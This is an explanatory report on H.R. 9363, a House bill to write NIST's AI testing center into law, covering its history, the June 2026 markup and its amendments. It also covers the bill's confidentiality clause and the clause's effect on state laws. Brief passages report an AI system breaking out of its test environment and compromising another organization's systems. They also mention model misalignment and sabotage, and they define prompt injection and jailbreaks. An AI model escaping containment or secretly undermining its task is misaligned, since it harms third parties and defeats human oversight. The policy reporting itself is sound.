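# The AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363): the House Science Committee's bill for a federal AI security center

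## What is the federal AI center, and why does it have no law of its own?

On 25 June 2026, the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology voted 29 to 0 to send H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, to the full House. The bill would give a statutory basis to a small Commerce Department office that tests advanced AI systems and has operated since 2023 without a law of its own.

The center began as the U.S. AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), during a wider switch from "AI" to "SI". *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) described that switch as an effort to shift the narrative. The bill would give the center a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation,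 again abbreviated CAISI. A 16 June draft of the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) uses the new name in its main clause but the 2025 name in its table of contents.

### A testing office inside a measurement agency

The center has remained at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) throughout. According to NIST's own history (2009), Congress founded the agency in 1901 because the country's second-rate measurement infrastructure put American industry behind its rivals in Britain and Germany. Its scientists work on atomic clocks, computer chips, the electric grid and many other technologies that depend on consistent measurements. In testimony, NIST describes itself as a non-regulatory agency. It publishes standards and guidelines that companies may adopt, but it does not license their products or fine them.

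That makes it an unlikely place for an office concerned with AI and national security, but Congress had already given NIST a role in AI. A section of the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, in force since January 2021, requires NIST to advance AI standards and guidelines and to support a framework for managing AI's risks. It also permits NIST to support research on the safety and robustness of AI systems, including their ability to withstand attack, and on benchmarks and audit methods. A 2022 amendment added testbeds, where researchers can look for conditions that make a system fail. The standards and the risk framework are voluntary.

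There was also a technical reason, which was that nobody had settled how to measure what a frontier model (one among the most capable at a given time) can do. When the center set out its strategy in May 2024, NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* listed among the obstacles a lack of standardized metrics for such models and underdeveloped methods of testing and validation. Before anyone can determine whether a model has a dangerous capability, such as helping an amateur make a pathogen, someone has to design a test whose result a second laboratory could reproduce. Designing such tests is ordinary work for a measurement agency.

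NIST has no regulatory power, so it cannot punish a developer for what the center finds in an unreleased model. That presumably makes developers more willing to let the center examine their models. But without regulatory power, NIST also cannot stop them from refusing.

### How the center came into being in 2023

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave federal agencies a long set of instructions about AI. The order gave the secretary of commerce, acting through NIST's director, 270 days to produce guidelines for developing safe and secure AI systems (Federal Register, 2023). This work included creating benchmarks for evaluating AI capabilities, especially those that could cause harm in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. NIST also had to write guidelines for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, and help make test environments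 available.

Another section of the order directed the secretary to require developers of the most powerful models to report on their training runs, security measures and red-team test results. The authority for this came from the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defense. Until the secretary chose a better threshold, the requirement covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers had to report to the government, but they did not have to let the center test anything.

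Later that week the Department of Commerce (2023) announced that it would establish the AI Safety Institute within NIST to support its new responsibilities. The institute would help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of AI models and for authenticating AI-generated content. It would also provide test environments for researchers to evaluate emerging risks and address known impacts, and align its work with similar institutes in allied countries, beginning with Britain's. Gina Raimondo, then secretary of commerce, cited NIST's long history of developing standards to justify the choice of agency.

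MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, credits the executive order with creating the institute, but according to Commerce's announcement, the president assigned tasks to the department, which set up an office to help carry them out. Either way, Congress took no part. An administration can set up an office by announcement in a week, and this speed was an advantage. Within a year, Commerce reported that the center had a staff, a consortium of about 280 members, agreements with leading AI companies on research and testing, and one completed test of an advanced model before its release. But the next administration can alter such an office just as quickly, also by announcement.

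### What Lutnick changed in 2025

President Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, according to NIST's *AI Congressional Mandates, Executive Orders and Actions*. The center, which had been set up to support the order's tasks, continued to operate.

The center's existence was not secure. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* reported that the center had narrowly escaped major cuts by DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting team, and would be renamed within days. According to a draft press release, it would keep largely the same responsibilities. The name that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on 3 June 2025 dropped the word "safety", which was still in the name Axios had reported.

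In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation in the guise of national security, then said, "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." It is unclear which standards he meant, because the guidelines that NIST writes for AI developers are voluntary and the reporting duty in Biden's order had ended with the order in January. In the same statement, Lutnick promised that the center would keep AI systems "secure to our national security standards". Carvao (2025), commenting the next day, found the language somewhat contradictory and saw a change of emphasis from safety to secure innovation.

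The task list that came with the statement dropped the authentication of AI-generated content, one of the center's original jobs, and no longer mentioned the "known impacts" of AI. The center was now to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Its foreign role changed most. In 2023 it was to align its work with allied institutes, but in 2025 Lutnick asked it to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. It was also given the new job of comparing American AI systems with those of adversaries and searching the adversaries' systems for backdoors and other covert behavior.

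Much about the center stayed the same, including its place in NIST. It would still help industry develop voluntary standards, and it would still make voluntary agreements with developers, under which companies let the center test their systems although no law requires them to. The narrower list of risks was also less of a change than it seemed, because Biden's order had already singled out cybersecurity and biosecurity. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the change. In a statement that MacKenzie published for the group in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Carson said that the core mission was continuing under a new name and that the challenge for lawmakers was now to give the center enough resources and authority.

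Carson's reading has held up fairly well on the center's tasks. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center's current page, lists them almost word for word as they were in June 2025, with "AI" changed to "SI".

### What an office without a statute lacks

Codifying an office means writing it into statute, so that only another law can abolish it. The center has never been codified, and FedScoop reports that it "lacks a formal authorization from Congress".

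Much of the center's work falls under the section of the U.S. Code that gives NIST its AI mission, which covers research on safety and robustness, benchmarks, testbeds and cooperative research agreements. But that section doesn't mention the center, so a secretary of commerce could close it, hand its remaining work to another part of NIST, and still claim to be following the section.

The center's mission is just as easy to change. Lutnick dropped the authentication of AI-generated content and reversed the center's stance on foreign regulation in a single statement, without needing anyone's vote. The bill would put the center's main activities and its director's duties in statute, so an administration would have to persuade Congress to remove any of them. The administration could still neglect a duty or interpret it narrowly.

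Congress has authorized funding for NIST's AI work as a whole, rising from $64 million for fiscal 2021 to $93.7 million for fiscal 2025, the last year listed. None of these authorizations sets an amount for the center.

In July 2024 the Federation of American Scientists (2024) and others sent the Senate Commerce Committee a letter from 50 groups asking it to authorize the center. They argued in part that a statutory basis would ensure that companies of all sizes kept a voice in the development of standards. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* called for permanent authorization, adequate funds and a staff of well-paid, nonpartisan technical experts. In the House, Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has been a steady sponsor of the idea. According to MeriTalk, his effort to codify the center builds on the recommendations of a bipartisan AI task force that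 he co-led in the previous Congress. The House Science Committee approved an earlier bill of this kind, *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024), in September 2024, but it did not become law. The center has no law of its own because a president and a department created it without one, and Congress has not yet passed one despite support among its members.

### From introduction to law

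After a member introduces a bill, the House refers it to the committee that handles its subject. Obernolte introduced H.R. 9363 on 18 June 2026. The official House record lists four cosponsors, including Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, and Brian Babin, the Science Committee's chairman. The committee took up the bill quickly, a week after it was introduced.

The committee meeting of 25 June was a markup, in which members discuss a bill's text, offer amendments, vote on them, and finally vote on whether to report the bill, which means sending it to the whole chamber for further consideration. *The Appropriations Process*, a Congressional Research Service guide (Saturno and Lynch, 2023), describes this routine in the committees that handle spending, and it is much the same in other committees. An "amendment in the nature of a substitute" replaces the entire text of a bill, and members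 then propose their further changes to the new version. Obernolte offered one for H.R. 9363, and the committee adopted it by voice vote.

After markup, the next stage is the House floor, where all members can vote. For major bills, the House often first adopts a special rule, a resolution from its Rules Committee that sets how long debate will last and which amendments members may offer. If the House passes the bill, it goes to the Senate, which has its own committees and procedure and can change the text or ignore it. Both chambers must pass identical text before the bill can go to the president for signature. The 25 June vote completed only the House committee stage.

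The bill would not fund the center even if it were signed into law. Congress handles spending in two steps, as *Overview of the Authorization-Appropriations Process* (Heniff, 2006) explains. An authorization is a law that creates or continues an agency or program, and it may also permit Congress to fund it later, often up to a stated sum. An appropriation is a separate law that provides the funds, usually for one fiscal year (October to September). Only an appropriation lets an agency commit the Treasury to pay for anything, and the agency generally may not exceed the amount or spend it on other purposes.

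Congress has funded the center without passing a law that authorizes it. For fiscal 2026 it appropriated up to $10 million, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*. H.R. 9363 would authorize $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 through fiscal 2032, but enacting it would not by itself give the center more money. Each year the appropriations committees would propose an amount in a separate bill, which could be $20 million, $10 million again, or nothing.

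The center has already received an appropriation without an authorization of its own. Authorization is supposed to come first. Tollestrup, in testimony on the history of the process, quotes an 1837 House rule against appropriations "for any expenditure not previously authorized by law". But the requirement comes from the rules of the two chambers, not the Constitution, and a chamber can waive its own rules. Appropriators can also cite NIST's broad statutory mission in AI. An authorization would give the center its own purpose and funding figure, agreed on by Congress as a whole, which supporters could cite each year when appropriators divide the money.

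## What did the committee decide on 25 June 2026?

The committee approved H.R. 9363 by a vote of 29-0. Before the vote, it adopted three amendments, on AI agents, explainability and autonomous AI research, to Obernolte's substitute text. Sponsors withdrew four other amendments, including one on child safety. The committee also approved nine other AI bills that day.

### Who supported the bill, and why

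Besides Foushee and Babin, the bill's original cosponsors were two Republicans, Tracey Mann of Kansas and Scott Franklin of Florida. The American Institute of Physics' bill tracker entry, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), lists five Republican and two Democratic cosponsors.

The bill's official purpose, as published by the U.S. House of Representatives, is to ensure continued American leadership in AI research, development and evaluation. This statement of purpose does not mention risk. Babin made a similar case in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*. He tied the bill to President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, particularly its goal of protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattack, and warned that the Chinese Communist Party was investing heavily in AI. He also praised the day's bills for relying on voluntary standards.

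In *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement at Full Committee Markup* (2026), Zoe Lofgren of California, the committee's senior Democrat, called H.R. 9363 "critical legislation" and described the center as a bipartisan initiative to measure the risks of advanced AI systems. She did not mention China. In Roll Call's account, Obernolte spoke mostly about the bill's limits on funding and staff, which he wanted to raise.

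The two parties' summaries after the vote differed in the same way. The House Science Committee's Republican majority stressed in a statement that the bill would preserve NIST's nonregulatory role by denying the proposed center any power to make or enforce rules. *Rep. Foushee-led Generative AI Labeling, Frontier AI Safety, and Data Center Measures* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, omitted that point but mentioned that the center was once the AI Safety Institute and that the bill would allow cooperation with safety institutes abroad. The bill contains both provisions, so both summaries are accurate.

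### The amendments the committee adopted

There is no record of how each member voted on Obernolte's substitute because it was a voice vote, in which members call out "aye" or "no" and the chair judges which side has won. The House Science Committee described the changes in the substitute as conforming and technical. They did not fix the confusion over the center's name, since the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) still has the 2025 name in its table of contents.

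Three Democrats then added to the proposed center's duties, each by voice vote.

**AI agents.** The substitute already directed the proposed center to help NIST's laboratories develop standards for testing "covered" AI systems, the bill's term for those with implications for national or economic security. The *Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026) from Bill Foster of Illinois adds standards for testing systems that can interact with their environment, receive information and take "self-directed actions" toward a user's goal. Developers usually call these systems agents. An agent might search the web, write a program and run it without asking its user to approve each step.

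Foster's wording applies to agents whether or not they are covered systems. He presumably wanted the standards work to include agents with no obvious connection to national security. An agent built on an ordinary model can still delete a company's files or send money to the wrong account. The committee's summary says that the amendment "ensures development of agentic AI standards", which slightly overstates its effect. The proposed center would support NIST's laboratories in this work, and companies could ignore the resulting standards.

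**Explainability and interpretability.** Foushee's 2026 amendment of the same title (number 083) provides that the standards for testing covered systems include testing to advance their "explainability and interpretability". Researchers use the two terms in overlapping ways, but explainability usually means being able to give a person the reasons for an output, and interpretability means understanding the processes inside the model that produced it. Both are hard with current models because developers train them on data instead of writing out the rules they follow. A tester who sees only a model's answers may therefore miss a fault that the test questions did not trigger.

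Foushee's amendment made a modest change. The substitute already listed interpretability among the ways to measure and improve the security and reliability of AI systems. The amendment added explainability and connected both to the testing of covered systems. Rep. Valerie Foushee's office gave a general reason, saying she was proud of measures that would improve the government's capacity to test and evaluate frontier systems.

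**Autonomous AI research.** An amendment from George Whitesides of California (2026) makes two changes. The first expands the evaluations that the proposed center would carry out under voluntary agreements with developers. The substitute named cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats as risks to examine. The amendment adds autonomous AI research and development, meaning AI systems that build better AI systems with little or no human help. But the center would have to test for this only "as considered practicable and appropriate".

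His second change adds a duty to assess trends in how far AI systems can contribute to scientific breakthroughs. In its summary, the committee merged the two changes and said that the center would assess trends in autonomous AI research. In the text, that duty covers scientific research in general and does not single out AI research.

Whitesides explained his concern more fully in late August, when he and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, introduced a separate bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act (MeriTalk, *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI*, 31 August 2026). According to his office's *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the largest AI companies increasingly use their own systems to run experiments and write code, and the public does not always see the most advanced ones, so the government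 has no reliable way to tell how fast this is speeding up. Whitesides said that small glitches could "snowball into major security risks" once machines train machines.

The August announcement also cited two events from July, after the markup. An AI system broke out of its test environment and compromised another organization's production systems. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies also signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately pace automated AI development.

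The June amendment was limited compared with the August bill. The August bill would have the center monitor how AI systems develop later AI models. It would let federal evaluators ask developers for internal figures, including estimates of how much work AI completes without human review. It would also make tests of autonomous research a standard part of evaluations before release. The June amendment would leave such tests to the center's discretion and give the center no new authority to request internal figures.

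### The child safety amendment

Foushee withdrew her other proposal for H.R. 9363, number 081, also titled *Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026). It would have required the proposed center to assess child safety problems in AI systems that many minors use or that pose a heightened risk to them. The center would also have supported standards for measuring risks to minors and for "safety-by-design", the practice of addressing such risks while building a product.

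The committee and Foushee's office both described the amendment as a child safety measure, but it would also have added "model misalignment" and "model sabotage" to the threats that the center's work on security measures must address. Misalignment usually means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The amendment did not define sabotage, which could refer to a model that secretly undermines its task or to a person who damages a model. All the threats already on the substitute's list, such as tampering with a model or stealing it, are things people do to AI systems or ways data leaks out of them. Foushee's two additions would have extended the list to what a model might do on its own. Another clause would have let the center evaluate systems from any country, not only those from the United States and foreign adversaries.

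The withdrawal did not rule out any of this work. The substitute lets the director evaluate any AI system he or she considers relevant, and its list of threats is not exhaustive. The director could probably take up child safety or misalignment, but Congress could not point to a specific duty if the director ignored them.

Whitesides proposed amending another bill to cover sharing screen-time information for parental controls, then withdrew the amendment. April McClain Delaney, a Maryland Democrat, withdrew an amendment on verifying users' ages. But the committee adopted a Whitesides amendment for workshops on gaps in the evidence about how classroom AI affects children. Members seem to have been more willing to study effects on children than to give NIST new work on products that children use.

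After the markup, Lofgren welcomed the passage of the ten bills but said that Republicans had struck down several Democratic priorities or barred them from consideration, on subjects including youth exposure to AI (Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren, *Ranking Member Lofgren Applauds Passage of Ten AI Bills*, 2026). She did not name Foushee's amendment, so it is unclear whether Republican pressure led to its withdrawal.

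### The other nine bills

The table lists the ten bills with the votes the House Science Committee recorded and the lead sponsors Lofgren named. NSF is the National Science Foundation, which funds research and education.

| Bill | Lead sponsor | What it would do | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9363, AI Security and Innovation Act | Obernolte (R) | Establish the proposed center at NIST | 29-0 |
| H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act | Ross (D) | Have NIST run a voluntary program for reporting AI flaws | 29-0 |
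| H.R. 6461, READ AI Models Act | McBride (D) | Have NIST develop a template for documenting AI models | 35-0 |
| H.R. 8893, Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act | Foushee (D) | Have NIST support standards for detecting and labeling AI-generated content | 35-0 |
| H.R. 9334, Workforce for AI Trust Act | Lofgren (D) | Fund NSF fellowships and have NIST describe the skills that AI work needs | 35-0 |
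| H.R. 9341, AI-Ready Federal Data Guidelines Act | Babin (R) | Have NIST write voluntary guidelines for preparing federal data to train AI | 29-0 |
| H.R. 9372, Data Infrastructure Energy Measurement and Standards Act | Subramanyam (D) | Have NIST improve measurement of data centers' energy and water use | 34-1 |
| H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act | Obernolte (R) | Establish a shared national supply of computing power and data for AI research | 29-0 |
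| H.R. 5351, NSF AI Education Act | Fong (R) | Fund AI scholarships, fellowships and training | 33-0 |
| H.R. 5584, LIFT AI Act | Kean (R) | Fund AI literacy teaching in schools | 34-1 |

Seven of the ten would give NIST something to do. Four of those, besides H.R. 9363 itself, come close to the center's work.

**H.R. 9333** comes closest. Ross's (2026) *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* directs NIST to support the voluntary reporting and tracking of AI flaws, in consultation with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the federal agency that helps defend civilian networks. NIST would create a national database of flaws or adapt an existing one. Lofgren compared it to the National Vulnerability Database, where NIST catalogs software security flaws.

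Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat, defined a flaw broadly, as conditions or behaviors that allow a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. A flaw can exist even if nobody was harmed or meant harm. For example, if a developer forbids its chatbot to give instructions for making a poison and a user finds a phrasing that gets them anyway, that is a flaw even if the user never makes the poison. The bill's approach to incidents is more cautious. NIST would bring interested parties together to consider a voluntary tracking process and assess whether it would be worth the cost, then report to Congress within three years.

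H.R. 9363 would also have the proposed center evaluate vulnerabilities and flaws, so the two bills overlap. They could also complement each other. The center would mostly examine systems that developers submit under an agreement, while the database could collect problems that outsiders find in systems already in use. The center might then use those reports to decide what to test for next. But H.R. 9333 assigns the program to NIST's director without mentioning the center, and authorizes no money for the program.

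**H.R. 6461** concerns what developers disclose about their models. In *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 6461*, McBride proposes a pilot program in which NIST would draw up a structured template and technical guidelines for documenting AI models and their data. The Office of Rep. Sarah McBride compared the result to a nutrition label in *McBride Introduces Bipartisan “READ AI Models Act” to Bring More Transparency* (2025). It argued that school districts, small businesses and local governments have no consistent way to document how a model works, what data went into it or how it was tested. A common template would make this information easier to compare, but it would still come from the developer. The center's evaluations could provide an outside check on some of it.

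**H.R. 8893** would return to NIST a job the center lost in 2025, authenticating AI-generated content. The bill assigns this work to NIST as a whole, which would support standards for identifying where digital content came from and for labeling what AI has created or altered.

**H.R. 9334** is mainly about training, but the committee adopted Foushee's amendment (2026), which would let NIST fund universities and nonprofit research organizations to test AI systems independently. That could include tests in realistic settings with actual users, which a small federal office would have trouble arranging alone.

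The sharpest exchange of the day concerned H.R. 9372. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, said the majority had threatened to pull the bill if she offered an amendment on how data centers' energy and water use affects nearby communities. She did not offer it. According to Roll Call, Babin replied that he encouraged "robust debate" but that members should not assume the committee would automatically consider an amendment.

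### What the unanimous vote indicates

The vote is good evidence that the basic idea of writing the center into law has support in both parties. The committee's chairman cosponsored the bill, its senior Democrat called it critical, and no one voted against it. The Republican majority also accepted three Democratic amendments that gave the proposed center more to do.

However, eight of the ten bills that day passed without opposition, and the other two drew one "no" vote each, from Mike Kennedy of Utah on H.R. 5584 and Daniel Webster of Florida on H.R. 9372. The vote is therefore weak evidence that members considered H.R. 9363 more important than, say, guidelines for federal data. At least six members who voted on other bills did not vote on H.R. 9363.

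The committee approved H.R. 5351, the education bill, 33 to 0, despite disagreement over two Democratic amendments that failed in recorded votes. One, from Foushee, would have codified an NSF program to broaden participation in AI research. The other, from Andrea Salinas of Oregon, would have allowed up to eight AI centers at community colleges or technical schools.

No disagreement over H.R. 9363 reached a recorded vote. Withdrawing an amendment lets a member put an idea on the record without risking a defeat or dividing the bill's supporters. Besides the child safety proposal, the withdrawn amendments dealt with money and hiring. Two of them came from Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, so the unsettled questions did not simply divide Republicans from Democrats. The 29 members approved the text without the changes he had proposed in those two amendments.

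The committee also did not vote on whether the proposed center should have regulatory power, because none of the seven amendments to the substitute would have granted it. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who is drafting a broader AI bill with Obernolte, told Inside Lowell, in *House Panel Approves Key Trahan AI Priorities*, that she was especially proud of the center's bill. But she said Congress still needed to give the center authority to create standards for judging whether a frontier model is safe "before it ships".

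## What would the bill have the center do, and what would it forbid?

The committee approved Obernolte's substitute of 22 June with three amendments. The amended text would add section 5304 to the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, the law that coordinates federal AI research. The secretary of commerce would have 60 days from enactment to establish the center within NIST. The center's director would have many duties but almost no power over anyone outside the government. The strictest prohibition in the text would bar governments from using information to regulate the developer that gave it to the center.

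### The three activities

The House Science Committee's substitute begins with three activities that the center "shall carry out":

- measure risks related to AI systems, including risks to national and economic security
- support the exchange of information between federal agencies and bodies outside the government, to help reduce those risks
- support activities to ensure continued American leadership in AI research, development and evaluation

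National and economic security are only examples in the first item, so the center could also measure other kinds of risk, such as bad advice from a medical chatbot. Most of the director's specific duties are narrower, but the last one permits any other action necessary to carry out the three activities.

The committee's earlier bill, the *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2024), would have had its center study the reliability, robustness, resilience, security and safety of AI systems. The 2026 substitute does not contain the word "safety", but it requires all three of its center's activities, whereas the 2024 bill made many optional.

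The 2024 bill would also have required a consortium of researchers, companies and civil society groups to support the center. The substitute has no consortium and would only require the director to "seek to consult" private bodies he or she considers appropriate, including small businesses, academics and nonprofits.

### Protecting AI systems from attack

The director's first duty is to evaluate and improve security measures for covered AI systems and to try to reduce the risk of their misuse. The substitute lists seven threats that this work must address, but does not define them. In their usual senses they are:

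- Model serialization attacks: harmful code hidden in the file that stores a model, which runs when someone loads the file.
- Model tampering: unauthorized changes to a model that alter its behavior.
- Data leakage: the escape of private information from a model or the system around it.
- Adversarial prompt injection: hostile instructions planted in something an AI system reads, such as a web page, so that it acts for the attacker instead of the user.
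- Model extraction: copying a model or its abilities without the owner's permission.
- Model jailbreaks: requests worded to get around a model's restrictions.
- Supply chain attacks: interference with the software, data or hardware that a developer obtains from others.

The same seven threats appear in the same order in the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a much longer discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released earlier in June.

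This duty mostly concerns threats to AI systems. The tests described below cover whether a system could itself help someone attack a power grid. Jailbreaks belong to both subjects, because someone may get around a model's restrictions to use it in an attack.

The center's duty to "improve" security measures would be weaker than it sounds, because the center could find a weakness in a company's defenses and recommend a repair but could not require the company to make it.

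### Testing with and without the developer's agreement

Under the substitute, the director must set up a process for voluntary agreements to evaluate covered AI systems. The evaluations would cover risks to national or economic security, including those related to cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. They might examine, for example, how much a system helps someone break into a computer network or build a weapon. Whitesides's amendment, which the House Science Committee adopted, added autonomous AI research to the subjects to be evaluated, where practicable and appropriate.

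The tests could be classified or unclassified. A realistic test of what information a model can provide about nuclear weapons may depend on secret facts, and an unclassified version might miss the most important ones. But a developer's employees who lack security clearances could not see a classified result, even one about their own model.

The duty is only to establish a process. The substitute sets no minimum number of tests and does not require them to happen before a model is released. It also does not specify how much access a developer must give or when the developer may withdraw. The director and the developer would have to settle these matters in their agreement.

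Organizations other than developers could also sign one. A "covered entity" is an organization or group of organizations with a demonstrated ability to develop or evaluate a covered AI system, so a university laboratory that tests other people's models could qualify.

Under a separate duty, the director must evaluate covered systems from the United States and from foreign adversaries. The bill gives "foreign adversary" the meaning of "covered nation" in a defense procurement law, which names China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. These evaluations don't depend on an agreement. For example, the center could test a chatbot through its public website, or download an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the numbers it uses to compute its outputs. The director must also evaluate security vulnerabilities, flaws and malign foreign activity that result from AI systems, and any other AI system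 the director considers relevant.

The bill would require the center to evaluate American systems and makes no exception for unreleased ones, but no clause compels a company to hand one over. This limits what the center could test without an agreement, because it would need the developer's cooperation to evaluate an unreleased model.

### Standards and comparisons with adversaries

The director must also help NIST's laboratories develop standards, guidelines and best practices and encourage companies to adopt them voluntarily. One subject is how to test covered systems. Foushee's amendment, which the House Science Committee adopted, expanded this to include how to advance the systems' explainability and interpretability. Another subject is how to measure and improve the security and reliability of AI systems in general, including robustness (whether a system keeps working properly under unusual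 or hostile conditions), data center security, and protective features built into hardware. The committee also adopted Foster's amendment, which added the testing of AI agents.

The center would then assess whether covered entities are adopting these standards and what prevents them from doing so. Congress could learn from the assessment how many companies ignored the standards.

The center's last major duty is to assess trends in AI development at home and in adversary countries, including how far their systems differ at "key artificial intelligence capabilities milestones". The director would choose the milestones, which could change the result considerably, since a country whose best model scores lower might still lead in cheap models that anyone can run. The substitute does not require the center to publish its reasons for choosing one measure over another.

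The secretary would report some of this work each year to the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee. The report would have to compare American and adversary capabilities and describe any new or emerging ones that could affect national or economic security. It would also have to cover abilities that the director expects AI systems to "plausibly" have in the coming years, so the center would need to make forecasts in addition to measuring current systems.

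### What would count as a "covered AI system"?

The substitute doesn't define this term. Within 180 days of enactment, the director and the under secretary who oversees NIST would have to publish a definition that identifies the "characteristics and capabilities" of AI systems with national or economic security implications. The director could update it later.

They would have to coordinate with the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the director of national intelligence, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and any other agency the director considers appropriate. The substitute does not make clear whether these bodies would have a veto. They would also have to run a research program to measure over time what AI systems can and cannot do, in consultation with developers and others outside the government.

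A numerical threshold would have been simpler than a definition based on capabilities. The discussion draft from Obernolte and Trahan defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same figure as in Biden's 2023 order. A developer can calculate whether its model exceeds that threshold before anyone tests it. But a small model trained specifically on biological data could be dangerous and still fall far below the threshold. A definition based on capabilities could cover it, though someone might have to test the model first to find out whether it qualifies.

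Much depends on the definition:

- The duty to evaluate security measures applies only to covered systems.
- Voluntary agreements would cover only the testing of covered systems.
- An organization is a covered entity only if it can develop or evaluate a covered system.
- The confidentiality clause protects only information from covered entities.

The last point could matter to a new company. If the company brings the center its first powerful model and the test shows that the model is harmless, it might not have shown that it could develop a covered system. It is unclear whether the clause would then protect the documents it had already supplied. Other exemptions for trade secrets might apply, but they don't offer the same assurance. The director could avoid the problem with a broad definition or a provision in the agreement.

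The secretary must establish the center within 60 days and appoint its director within three months, but the definition could take 180 days. Until the definition appeared, it would be unclear which companies the confidentiality clause protected.

A definition broad enough to cover nearly every major AI product would not help the center choose what to test. "Economic security," for example, could mean the theft of industrial secrets, dependence on a foreign supplier, or perhaps the loss of many jobs to automation. But developers would have less reason to fight a broad definition than they would under a regulatory law, because coverage imposes no duties on a company.

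### Confidentiality

The confidentiality clause gives three protections to any information that a covered entity provides to the director for the center's duties.

The first is an exemption from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request records from federal agencies. A journalist or competitor could not use the act to get a developer's documents from the center. The second bars making the information public without the covered entity's consent. The third bars any "Federal, State, local, or Tribal government" from using the information to regulate the entity's activities related to that information.

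The case for these protections is fairly strong in a voluntary program, because a company may not offer its model for testing if it expects a regulator to receive its internal test results. The drawback is that officials could learn of a serious danger and be unable to use the best evidence of it against the company responsible.

The clause doesn't clearly cover the center's own findings, such as test scores. A developer provides a model and perhaps some documents, but the center produces the score, so one could argue that the developer never "provided" it. A developer would probably answer that the center needed confidential access to produce it. The agreement could settle the point, and a careful developer would insist that it do so.

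The clause might also leave a company unprotected when someone else gives the center information about its model. If an independent laboratory submits findings about the model, the clause requires the laboratory's consent for publication, because the laboratory provided the information. The ban on regulatory use would likewise protect the laboratory's activities.

The clause restricts publication but does not forbid sharing within the government. One of the center's three activities is to support the exchange of information, and the director must consult the departments of Energy, Defense and Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies. Those departments and agencies could receive a developer's information and use it to defend their networks, but no federal agency could use it to regulate the developer. This restriction would also apply to the Commerce Department itself, which controls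 exports of some advanced technology.

The director could also share information with similar centers in other countries, except foreign adversaries. The ban on regulatory use covers only American governments, so as written, it would not stop an allied government from using the information to regulate the developer it came from in its own market. A developer could ask the center to promise in the agreement not to share its information abroad.

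The confidentiality clause is in a section that would expire after five years. The substitute has no separate provision for information the center already holds by then.

### What the clause could mean for state AI safety laws

California and New York both passed laws on frontier models in 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish their plans for managing severe risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements. H.R. 9363 would repeal neither law and contains no general override of state AI laws. The dispute would be over how a state may use information that a developer has also given to the center.

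On a narrow reading, the ban applies only to the center's copy of a developer's submission. California could not get that copy from a federal official and use it to fine the company. It could still require the company to report an incident directly to the state and use that report, even if the company had described the same incident to the center.

On a broad reading, once a developer had told the center about an incident, the ban would stop California from using those facts to regulate the developer, even if the state also received them through its own reporting system. That would give a developer with a serious problem an incentive to tell the center first and then argue that the state had lost the right to act on it.

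The wording allows both readings, because it restricts the use of "any information shared with or provided to the Director" and makes no exception for information a state obtains independently. The drafting history adds to the ambiguity, because the substitute dropped a provision that accompanied a similar ban in both the 2024 bill and the 16 June draft from the U.S. House of Representatives. Under that provision, nothing in the new section would have changed a regulatory requirement to report information to a federal, state, local or tribal agency.

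The dropped provision would have protected only part of what the states need. It preserved a developer's duty to report to California but did not clearly preserve California's right to use the report, so parties could still have argued in court over whether the ban prevented that use. Even so, the provision would have made the broad reading of the ban less plausible, because there is little point in preserving a duty to send a regulator facts it may not use.

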